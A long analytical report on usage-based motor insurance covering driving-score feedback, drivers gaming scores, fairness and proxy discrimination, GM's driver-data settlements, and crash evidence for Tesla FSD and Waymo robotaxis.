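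Feedback without financial incentives has mixed results. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 240 teenagers in Ohio who had committed traffic violations. All of them, including the control group, had a recording device for six months, so the trial tested the effect of feedback separately from the effect of being watched. Alerts and fortnightly reports reduced the share of miles driven while speeding by 36%, but the rate of risky events, such as hard braking and speeding, was almost the same as in the control group. When parents also saw the reports and learned how to discuss them, the share of miles driven while speeding fell by 46% and the rate of risky events by 32%.

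These trials measured driving habits rather than crashes. If drivers averaged 0.05 claims a year, a trial would need about 37,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in claims over 20 weeks. The more ambitious FEEDBACK trial tests 20 weeks of personalised feedback and payments, with the aim of reducing crashes themselves.

### App use and driving style

App feedback can only work if people look at it. Cevolini and colleagues studied 498 new customers of an insurer in western Europe whose policy included a driving app but no financial rewards. The median customer-week had one 12-second visit to the app, and interest fell quickly after the first weeks.

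Among the 212 customers with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved significantly over time, 42 got worse and the rest showed no clear trend or hardly changed. Cevolini and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold of 0.20, at which chance alone would produce about 21 apparent improvements and as many declines. The results show little sign that the app made drivers safer in the long run.

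They did find that customers with low initial scores used the app more around the weeks when they drove better. The feedback may have helped, but the measure of app use included the week being scored, so customers may also have opened the app because they expected a good score. The customers with the best initial scores used the app most, although they had the least to learn from it.

The study also found that drivers with low initial scores tended to improve and those with high initial scores tended to get worse. Cevolini and colleagues explain this mainly by how much room each group had to improve. Chance would produce the same pattern, because the study grouped drivers by their first week alone. Someone who had an unusually bad first week will probably score better later without any coaching. An insurer that rewards improvement on the first week's score would partly reward early bad luck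 and give customers a reason to drive badly at first.

### How drivers can game a score

A driver approaching a traffic light that turns yellow can brake firmly or keep going. If the score penalises hard braking but cannot detect the light, keeping going may protect the discount even when stopping would be safer. Stopping from 40 mph at 0.4 g takes about four and a half seconds. On a day when the car spends 200 seconds braking noticeably, counting this stop would lower the day's score by about 13 points under Tesla's current weights. Tesla removes the incentive to run yellow lights that the car detects by excluding braking for them, but the incentive remains in any score that relies on braking force alone.

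Drivers can also change the record instead of their driving. The Snapshot app labels the phone's owner as the driver or a passenger, and customers can correct the label for up to five days. The app makes mistakes, so customers need this option, but it also lets a driver claim to have been a passenger on a bad trip. In the phone-use trial, anyone in a paid group could gain by doing so. Delgado and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the app's original labels. The same three schemes still had a significant effect, so relabelling does not explain the results, though some drivers may have done it.

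Switching off the phone hides a trip completely. Cevolini and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a father who turns his phone off when he is late taking his daughter to school, then turns it on again for a calm drive to work. They note that one missing trip matters little over a long record and that an insurer could detect it from other data. But a few missing trips can matter if they contain much of the bad driving. If a driver brakes hard 20 times in 100 trips, and ten of those times are on five hurried trips, hiding those five trips would cut the recorded rate per trip by almost half.

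Drivers can also choose when to stop being monitored. In Jin and Vasserman's data, 27% of drivers who started monitoring did not finish, and nearly all of them left during a grace period in which the insurer told them their likely discount. In the programme Soleymanian and colleagues studied, 15% left in weeks 11 and 12, just after receiving an updated discount, which they could keep. The rules allowed this, but it means the insurer has the longest records for the people who liked their results. None of these studies measured how often customers deliberately hide or relabel trips.

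### Designs that resist gaming

An insurer can make a score harder to game by recording more context. A car with cameras can distinguish a stop at a yellow light from braking caused by following too closely. But the driver has to share more data and rely on the car's system to interpret the scene correctly. If the system fails to detect the light, the driver may have no way to prove that the penalty was wrong.

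Insurers can also keep the formula secret. Both US programmes did this while telling customers which habits counted, and drivers still improved. Secrecy makes it harder for drivers to work out which small change will earn the most points, but it also makes a price harder to check or challenge, and drivers may work on a habit that hardly affects their price. If the insurer also hid which habits it measured, its data would be closer to normal driving, but customers would not know what to improve. Changing the measures from month to month would be a compromise. Drivers would have to pay attention to all of them, but would struggle to understand why their price had changed.

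Cevolini and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in rewarding customers for using the app. If customers knew that opening the app raised their score, they could open it without reading anything. The researchers conclude that the reward would work only if the insurer did not disclose it, and they question whether an insurer can keep its scoring method secret.

Continuous monitoring deals with the problem of short trials most directly, because the insurer records the same driving that it insures. If the monitoring never stops, it doesn't matter whether people drive better because they are watched. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid even temporary monitoring, far more than the initial discount, which was worth about $29 at the sample's average premium. An insurer would probably also have to keep paying for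 good driving, since a permanent discount doesn't reward customers for continuing to drive well.

Drivers could still run yellow lights or switch off their phones under continuous monitoring. A device fixed in the car is harder to leave behind than a phone, but it cannot identify which member of a household is driving. An insurer that uses phones can compare the recorded distance with the car's odometer, which requires little extra data. A large gap would show that trips are missing, but not whether the customer hid them, lent the car to someone else or had a flat phone battery.

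## Is it fair to price people by how they drive?

Most motor insurers base prices partly on characteristics that customers cannot change or that have no obvious link to driving, such as age, gender, credit record and postcode. Driving data could replace some of these with what people do on the road. But jobs and neighbourhoods partly determine when, where and how far people drive, so a driving score can reproduce the old price differences. Fairness also depends on whether drivers agreed to the recording and can correct mistakes in it.

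### Can driving data replace age, gender and credit record?

The best evidence is for gender. Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín studied it in 2016 with survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as a first accident. *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness* (Boucher and Pigeon, 2024) summarises their result as showing that insurers don't need to distinguish between men and women if they know enough about driving habits. The Belgian and Canadian claims studies reached much the same conclusion.

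Suppose men drive 15,000 km a year, women drive 10,000 km, and both have four claims per million km. Men then have 0.06 claims a year and women 0.04. A tariff that ignores distance needs a gender factor of 1.5 to match these rates, while a tariff that charges by distance needs none. Under the distance-based tariff, a woman who drives 15,000 km pays as much as a man who drives the same distance. Men still pay 1.5 times as much as women on average, so charging by distance redistributes premiums within each gender without changing the gap between them.

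Some places have banned pricing by sex. Boucher and Pigeon list Montana, which did so in 1985, followed by states including California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan, and the European Union in 2012. Where insurers are allowed to use driving data, they can recover some of the information that such a ban removes.

Boucher and Pigeon tested five sensitive characteristics: credit score, age, sex, marital status and territory. They built models of claim frequency and severity from driving data and ordinary factors such as the car's age, leaving out the sensitive characteristics. They then checked whether each characteristic could still explain the difference between actual and predicted claims. For example, age would still help predict claims if young drivers had more of them than the model predicted, but the driving data would have made it redundant if the ratio of actual to predicted claims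 stayed at 1 for every age.

Boucher and Pigeon first ran this test on the synthetic dataset by So and colleagues. Age no longer mattered, and territory mattered only for one or two regions. Credit score mattered less but remained important. Sex was a poor test because men and women had almost the same claim frequency to begin with. They then repeated the analysis on the Canadian insurer's real records. Driving data still greatly reduced the need for age and marital status, but replaced much less of the effect of credit score and territory.

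The synthetic results are probably too optimistic. Boucher and Pigeon's most flexible model, a form of gradient boosting called XGBoost, reduced the prediction error for claim frequency by 31% on the synthetic data but by 11% on the real data, compared with predicting the same rate for everyone. They say they cannot clearly explain the difference, but the model may have learned to reproduce the patterns of the networks that generated the synthetic claims.

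In the study, hard braking and acceleration were only very weakly related to the sensitive characteristics, so Boucher and Pigeon doubt that driving style can replace those characteristics. Distance and the timing of trips are therefore more likely to have replaced age. The weak relation is also mildly reassuring, since a braking score that has little to do with age or credit record can't be a good proxy for them.

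### When a habit stands in for a group

A model can make age redundant by measuring whatever causes young drivers to crash more, or merely by inferring from the trips which drivers are young. An insurer that infers age this way is practicing proxy discrimination, which means using a permitted factor because it reveals a characteristic that the insurer is not allowed to use or says it does not use.

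For example, suppose young drivers have 0.10 claims a year and older drivers 0.05, whatever time they drive. Half of all customers often drive at night. Of these, 80% are young, compared with 20% of the other half. A model without age would predict 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09 claims a year for people who often drive at night and 0.06 for everyone else. An older person who often drives at night would then pay for 0.09 claims, almost twice their true rate, even though night driving doesn't raise the risk of a claim in this example.

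Boucher and Pigeon's test would not detect the problem. If the model used neither age nor night driving, it would predict 0.075 claims for every driver, and the ratio of actual to predicted claims would be twice as high for young drivers as for older ones. Adding night driving to the model would reduce this to about 1.6 times as high. Age would therefore seem less necessary, and if night driving revealed age perfectly, age would seem unnecessary.

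An insurer can avoid this by including age when it fits the model. It would find that night driving makes no difference among people of the same age. It could then calculate each price as an average over all ages, so nobody pays for their own age or for habits that correlate with it. In the example, everyone would pay for 0.075 claims.

Keeping a characteristic such as race out of prices is difficult because the insurer has to know that characteristic. Boucher and Pigeon had no data on race or ethnicity, although the Casualty Actuarial Society published their study in a series on race and insurance pricing. The risk is greatest for location data. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America, a US consumer group, told Checkbook, a consumer organisation, that insurers could use where people live and drive to label them as low-income. The federation also sees potential benefits if driving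 data lead insurers to drop factors unrelated to accident risk.

### Risks that drivers do not choose

Night driving may also be dangerous in itself. Under Tesla's current formula, a hospital worker with a late-night driving value of 10% has a predicted collision frequency 35% higher than someone who drives only by day, and a score six or seven points lower. If that estimate is right, the higher price is fair in the actuarial sense, because it matches the expected cost. It seems less fair to anyone who thinks people should pay more only for risks they can reasonably avoid.

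If an insurer charges some drivers less than their expected cost, someone else pays the difference. Suppose one customer in ten works late and has a 35% higher risk than day drivers. A common price would be 3.5% above what day drivers cost and 23% below what late workers cost. This subsidy adds little to each day driver's price because few customers work late. Subsidizing long commutes would cost other drivers more, since many people have one and distance is among the best predictors of claims. It would also remove the reward for driving less.

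Braking scores raise a different objection, because a driver may brake hard in response to another road user's mistake. Checkbook quotes the insurer Progressive acknowledging that its technology "lacks the ability to know when you're driving defensively", such as when a driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian. City drivers are likely to face these situations more often, and dense traffic has far more near-crashes per crash than empty roads. An insurer could correct for this by comparing drivers on similar roads, but that requires location data, which create the privacy and proxy problems described above.

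Two people who drive identically may also get different scores because one has a better-equipped car or more passengers. A Tesla can take a yellow light into account when scoring a driver, but a phone app cannot. The insurer GEICO warns customers that its app cannot tell who is using the phone during a trip, so a passenger who picks it up to change the route can lower the driver's score.

People who refuse monitoring can pay more without an explicit penalty. If the average claim rate is 0.05 and the 30% of customers who accept monitoring have a rate of 0.04, the remaining 70% average 0.054. An insurer that passes on the difference would charge them about 9% more, including careful drivers who refused to protect their privacy. This increase depends on safer people volunteering. In Boucher and Pigeon's portfolio, only 10% to 15% of customers chose telematics, and an unusually high share of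 them were risky drivers seeking a discount. Even so, volunteers may be safer than their rating factors predict, as they were in Jin and Vasserman's data.

Customers also find it hard to judge what they are agreeing to. When Checkbook looked at the ten largest US insurers, nine offered telematics, and many described only vaguely what they track. Among the three largest, only GEICO clearly explained what counts as distracted driving. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, found that most of the ten largest reserved the right to use the data when examining claims, so a customer who joins for a discount might supply evidence against their own claim.

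### Accurate prices and unequal errors

Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict even if the data are accurate and drivers consent. Calibration within each group requires that people with the same score have the same claim rate, whichever group they belong to. Equal error rates require that a low-risk driver be equally likely to receive a bad score in either group. An imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups have different shares of high-risk drivers.

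Suppose low-risk drivers average 0.05 claims a year and high-risk drivers average 0.10. High-risk drivers make up 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The insurer flags some drivers for a higher price. In both groups, 60% of flagged drivers and 10% of unflagged drivers are high-risk. The numbers for 1,000 drivers in each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high-risk | 120 | 360 |
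| Flagged, low-risk | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged, high-risk | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, low-risk | 720 | 360 |
| Claim rate of flagged drivers | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claim rate of unflagged drivers | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Low-risk drivers who are flagged | 10% | 40% |
| High-risk drivers who are not flagged | 40% | 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so the insurer charges each set of drivers what they cost. Yet a low-risk driver in group B is four times as likely to pay the higher price as one in group A, and a high-risk driver in group A is four times as likely to avoid it as one in group B.

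In general, if s is the share of high-risk drivers in a group, v the share of flagged drivers who are high-risk, and h the share of high-risk drivers whom the insurer flags, then

false alarm rate = s/(1 − s) × (1 − v)/v × h.

For group B this gives (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.9 = 0.40. If v and h are the same in two groups, the group with more high-risk drivers must have more false alarms, unless v is 1, in which case neither group has any.

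The insurer could equalise the false alarm rates by ignoring three quarters of the flags in group B, chosen at random. Only 10% of low-risk drivers there would then pay the higher price. But the claim rate among unflagged drivers in group B would rise from 0.055 to 0.068, because they would include 310 high-risk drivers. A price based on 0.055 would no longer cover their claims, and the insurer would have to charge other customers more or raise the price for group B.

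An insurer can check only the first standard directly. With enough claims, it can tell whether a group's average price matches its cost. For a group that makes up a tenth of the portfolio, it needs about 9,000 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group's ratio of actual to predicted claims is 10% higher than everyone else's. But nobody knows which individual drivers are low-risk, because a few clean years prove so little. Any figure for false alarms therefore depends on a model of how risk varies between drivers.

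### Who agreed to the recording?

General Motors (GM) supplied insurers with customers' driving data without the customers having to enrol with an insurer. Its OnStar connected-car service had a feature called Smart Driver that recorded how people drove. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegation that GM enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver between 2016 and 2024, mostly at dealerships, where staff earned bonuses for sign-ups. GM allegedly promised not to give insurers the data without consent, then sold it to data brokers under contracts showing that the brokers planned to supply insurers. The data included the start and end of each drive, hard braking, rapid acceleration and speeding.

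The attorneys general put the number of affected drivers at nearly 10.3 million, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) says that GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics. If both figures cover roughly the same people, GM received about $2 per driver, far less than the $93 the average customer in Jin and Vasserman's study would have given up to avoid monitoring.

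The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process and sold the data without consent. It finalised its order against GM and OnStar on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order bars GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category for firms such as these brokers. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. GM must let drivers get a copy of their data, request its deletion and opt out of most collection.

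In May 2026 California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM, subject to court approval, that requires the company to delete most of the driving data it kept and to ask both brokers to do the same. On 29 October, 36 attorneys general announced a $220 million settlement. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (2026) says that insurers had used the data in part to set rates for many consumers. The $220 million is about $21 per affected driver and 11 times what GM reportedly earned from selling the data. According to The Dispute Index's *GM says its terms allowed driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), the agreement gives consumers no restitution and contains no admission of liability.

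Drivers are seeking compensation from GM, LexisNexis and Verisk in a separate class action. GM argues that its user terms and privacy statement allowed the sharing. On 22 April 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia dismissed some claims and let others continue in *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reports that the surviving claims include wiretapping claims against GM and Fair Credit Reporting Act claims against the two brokers. The ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the case was still pending in November. A suit that Texas filed against GM in 2024, before the joint settlement, was also still pending then.

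Phone apps have led to similar disputes. Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had secretly used other companies' apps to log the routes of 45 million people. MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed Allstate and one Arity company from the suit because they are not based in Texas. The state appealed, and the appeal judges seemed divided at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). In the class action *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, before the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, customers say that secretly collected phone data led to higher premiums or refusals of cover.

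### What the law limits

Legislators have tried to control what data insurers collect, how they use it and what effects it has. Checkbook describes the rules in California, New York and Washington, and *From Explaining to Enabling* describes the EU's data protection and AI laws. The entry for Colorado summarises the state's Senate Bill 21-169 of 2021.

| Place | Main limits |
|---|---|
| California | Insurers may verify mileage if the customer agrees, but may not collect other driving data |
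| New York | Insurers may collect only what they need to calculate discounts, and may not use it to raise premiums or refuse renewal |
| Washington | Insurers need informed consent for devices that track location |
| Colorado | Insurers may not use outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics |
| European Union | No pricing by sex; limits on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

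California's investigation found that GM's data sales had not raised premiums for drivers in the state, probably because insurers there cannot use driving data to set rates. The same rule also means that a Californian who brakes gently and stays off the phone gets no credit for it until they build up a clean claims record.

New York's rule allows rewards but not penalties, but an insurer can create the effect of a penalty by raising the base premium. For example, it could raise everyone's base premium from $500 to $550 and offer a 10% discount for a good score. Drivers with good scores would pay $495, and everyone else would pay $50 more than before. The rule therefore protects people only if the regulator also checks the base premium.

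Colorado looks at results instead of listing forbidden data. It defines a practice as unfair if it relies on something correlated with a protected characteristic and harms the protected group more than its link to insurance costs justifies. This test is close to calibration within groups. In the example above, group B's higher share of flagged drivers would pass because its claims are also higher. The price for older people who drive at night would fail if age were protected. To apply the test to race, someone has to obtain or estimate each customer's race.

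EU law is less specific about telematics. The AI Act classes pricing systems as high-risk only for life and health insurance, so a driver has to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lawyers still debate whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

### Corrections and explanations

A driver who wants to challenge a price first has to see the record behind it. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office points out that people can request their reports from LexisNexis and Verisk. Deleting the original record is not enough once others have copies. GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled in the programme, and the states allege that it later removed them without withdrawing the data that brokers and insurers already held.

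Some driving records are accurate but misleading. If a driver brakes hard for a child, the record has no error to correct, but the insurer can draw the wrong conclusion from it. A record can also be wrong about who was driving. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs in the Arity litigation say the firm gave insurers data as a record of a person's driving when that person was not driving. A passenger in that position can at least try to prove who was.

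Drivers may also want to know what would lower their price. *From Explaining to Enabling* (October 2026) sets three requirements for such advice. It must be valid, meaning the model predicts a lower price after the change; actionable, meaning the customer can control what has to change; and reliable, meaning the actual outcome, not just the prediction, is likely to meet the target.

The study uses conformal prediction to test reliability. The insurer holds back some policies, measures how far actual outcomes exceed the model's predictions, and uses those errors to set an upper bound for each new prediction. At 80% confidence, the bound should hold for at least 80% of policies on average, but it may hold for a smaller share of customers with a particular profile. The insurer gives the advice only if the upper bound meets the target.

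The study applied four methods of generating recommendations to 98,058 synthetic telematics policies. In the test sample, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations met the standard for reliability. The share could be lower for real drivers, whose claims are harder to predict than synthetic ones. An insurer that applied this standard would have no advice for most of its customers.

Even advice that passes the test may not prevent crashes. The study states that its recommendations reflect statistical associations, not causes. The guarantee also assumes that the recommended profile comes from the same population as the policies held back. Someone who has always driven calmly may differ in other ways from someone who starts braking gently for a discount, so the first driver's claims are a poor guide to the second's.

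Whether changing a driving habit reduces crashes depends on the habit. Driving less should help, since a driver's claims rise with distance. Advice to brake less hard could work if the driver leaves a longer gap to the car ahead, but not if the driver runs yellow lights instead. Advice to avoid night driving is useless to someone who works late. Monitoring did reduce claims in Jin and Vasserman's study, but their data can't show which change in driving was responsible. To find out, an insurer would have to randomly assign customers different advice and compare their claims, not their scores.

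## What happens to the score when software drives the car?

Some cars now do part or all of the driving, so an insurer has to estimate the software's risk as well as the person's. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

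### One driver in many cars

By 2024, Waymo's taxis had driven 25 million miles, which would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 2,000 years. If the taxis all run the same software in similar conditions, an insurer can treat them as one driver with 2,000 years of experience. This removes much of the difficulty of judging an individual from sparse crash data.

But cars that run the same software also share its faults. An insurer with 100,000 human drivers and 0.05 claims per driver per year expects 5,000 claims a year, and chance typically moves the total by about 70. If one system drives all those cars and an update raises its claim rate by a fifth, the insurer gets 1,000 extra claims a year. Insuring more cars with the same system would not spread this risk.

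An update can also make old records a poor guide. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Jang's credibility model gives every city and every software version its own effect and pulls those with few crashes towards the average. In a simplified version for cities, the weight on a city's own record is

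Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1),

where n is the number of crashes and τ is roughly the typical proportional difference between cities. The same reasoning works for software versions. If their claim rates typically differ by 30%, a version with two claims gets a weight of 15% and one with 11 claims gets 50%. Waymo's taxis had 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, so a new version would need about that distance before its own record counted for half of the estimate. The company may well release another version first.

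Jang fitted the model to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. Each area's own record got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and sharing data between areas gave much better predictions than treating each one separately. More than 90% of the miles were in three of the areas, so the data provide little evidence about a new city. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but estimates that detecting whether this helps would take about 12 cities.

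### A fixed score of 100

Version 3.0 of Tesla's Safety Score gives every mile driven with FSD a score of 100. The combined score is an average weighted by miles, so a driver with a manual score of 89 who lets FSD drive half the time gets

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 89 = 94.5.

A score of 100 corresponds to 0.328 predicted collisions per million miles, so the rule assumes that FSD is as safe as a manual driver with no recorded bad habits. In its explanation of the score, Tesla gives no crash figures to support this.

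The fixed score leaves out the type of road, the weather, the software version and how well the person supervises. If the car shuts FSD off because the driver ignored its warnings, the manual score falls by 3.4 points, but the combined score of someone who uses FSD for 90% of their miles falls by only 0.34. The people who rely most on the software therefore lose the fewest points for failing to watch it. A driver with a manual score of 60 can also reach 96 by using FSD for 90% of their miles.

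### Tesla's evidence

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application for European approval, compares crash figures for FSD with those for manual driving in Teslas that have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The table covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025, mostly crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed.

| Type of road | Collisions with FSD | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
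|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

If the Safety Score predicts roughly this kind of collision, FSD's collision rates would correspond to scores of more than 100 on highways, about 97 on urban collectors and about 85 on local streets. This is only a rough comparison, because Tesla does not define the collisions behind the score. Still, FSD's collision rate on local streets is five times its rate on highways, and a single score for all FSD miles hides that difference.

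Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, FSD's rate would be only 48% lower.

Differences in where people use FSD could also distort the comparison within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving is. Suppose difficult conditions have four times the crash rate of easy ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 5% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles are in difficult conditions, FSD will have a 48% lower crash rate without making anyone safer. Drivers would have to be very selective for this to explain the whole gap, but a milder tendency to switch FSD off in difficult conditions could explain part of it.

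The dashboard also reports surrogate signals. With FSD, automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often, and there were 83 to 95% fewer harsh accelerations. On every type of road, major collisions fell by less than emergency braking did. An insurer that predicted FSD's collisions from its emergency braking, using the ratio between the two for human drivers, would therefore have overestimated its safety. Insurers can't assume that a near-miss indicates the same crash risk for software as for people. A plausible reason for the difference is that the software brakes early in ordinary traffic, which prevents many emergency activations, but still crashes in situations it does not recognise.

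FSD's collision rates have changed over time. On urban collectors, the rate fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, after a major software release. On local streets, FSD had 15 major collisions in October 2025, compared with about six expected from its rate over the previous nine months. The increase could be chance, since the dashboard has many such figures, but a fixed score would not change even if an update had made the system worse.

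Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe, and Tesla reports no collisions due to the system's performance. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such collisions is 3.8 per million miles, over seven times the rate of major collisions for manually driven Teslas in North America. The European test is therefore far too small to show that FSD is safer than a human driver.

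### Koopman's objections

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised a shorter report that Tesla published in November 2025. He objected first to Tesla's claim that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features, so almost any new car would do well in this comparison. Compared with manual driving in newer Teslas, FSD has 1.8 times fewer collisions per mile, a 44% reduction, which is close to the 48% from the dashboard figures.

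Koopman's other objections also apply to comparisons between Teslas:

- People probably use FSD on easier stretches of road, and those who use it may be safer drivers or live in safer places.
- Very severe crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.
- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while US crash-reporting rules use 30 seconds.
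- Tesla does not publish the number of deaths.

The five-second rule could matter because FSD has so few collisions. The dashboard lists 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 with manual driving. If the dashboard uses the same rule, and 100 of the manual collisions happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD was last on, counting them as FSD collisions would raise FSD's rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real number. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

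A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), also found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator NHTSA, calculated that using airbag crashes for both reduced an earlier claim of a tenfold advantage to about threefold. Benedetti added that this did not make FSD three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

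Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions, but it defends its approach on its website. It says that, of the US data it considered, tow-away crashes most closely match its major collisions. It also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the US average look too safe. It considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct and valid one. This is a good answer to the objection about old cars, but not to the one about easy miles, since an owner can use FSD on the motorway and drive through roadworks by hand. Tesla says the five-second rule allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take over, but Koopman replies that drivers can take much longer.

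FSD's collision rate in this comparison also depends on the driver supervising it. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians. Such interventions lower the collision rate, so the rate would not apply if drivers stopped watching.

Outsiders have little chance of settling the dispute. In a June 2026 letter, two US senators asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They noted that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The Dutch regulator RDW approved FSD in April 2026 and says it relied on its own tests instead of Tesla's statistics. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW will not publish its evaluation because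 that would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets.

### Evidence from liability claims

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims for Waymo's driverless cars with those for human drivers. Their study covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), the figures for human drivers come from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

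| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Claims expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 90% |

The middle column is calculated from the published reductions. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with only two injury claims. A 95% interval based on Waymo's claim count alone is a 71% to 99% reduction for bodily injury and 77% to 95% for property damage.

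This is stronger evidence than Tesla's. Liability claims mean much the same thing for both groups, the human benchmark accounts for where the cars drive, and the last column addresses the objection about old cars. No driver can take over just before a crash or switch the system off when the traffic gets difficult. But Waymo helped produce the study, and it decides where and when its taxis operate, so the results may not hold in a snowy city or on rural roads.

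*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent. Because the reductions vary by crash type, the remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers, and an insurer can't assume that they will cost the same on average.

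Waymo's newer figures are based on much more driving. Jang cites 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. The insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

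The type of crash also matters when comparing rates. Jang's 648 crashes amount to 5.6 per million miles, while Waymo's liability claims amount to 0.43. The crash reports include minor contacts and crashes that other drivers caused, so most never lead to a claim against Waymo.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars would have to drive

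3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

Fleets have grown far larger than that, and some of the differences are much bigger than 20%. Researchers can now measure police-reported crashes, injury crashes, airbag deployments and property damage claims for Waymo's taxis. Injury claims are just becoming measurable, but deaths are still too rare. At the average US rate, 200 million miles would produce about two deaths, so even a record with none would be weak evidence of a lower rate. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below average, it would need about 580 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower.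 Waymo could reach that distance within a few years, but the miles would be spread across several versions of its software.

Tesla's customers have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD. At the average US rate, that distance would involve about 70 deaths, which is enough to detect a large difference in the death rate. The main obstacles now are the lack of a complete public count of deaths and a fair comparison group.

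### What insurers charge for self-driven miles

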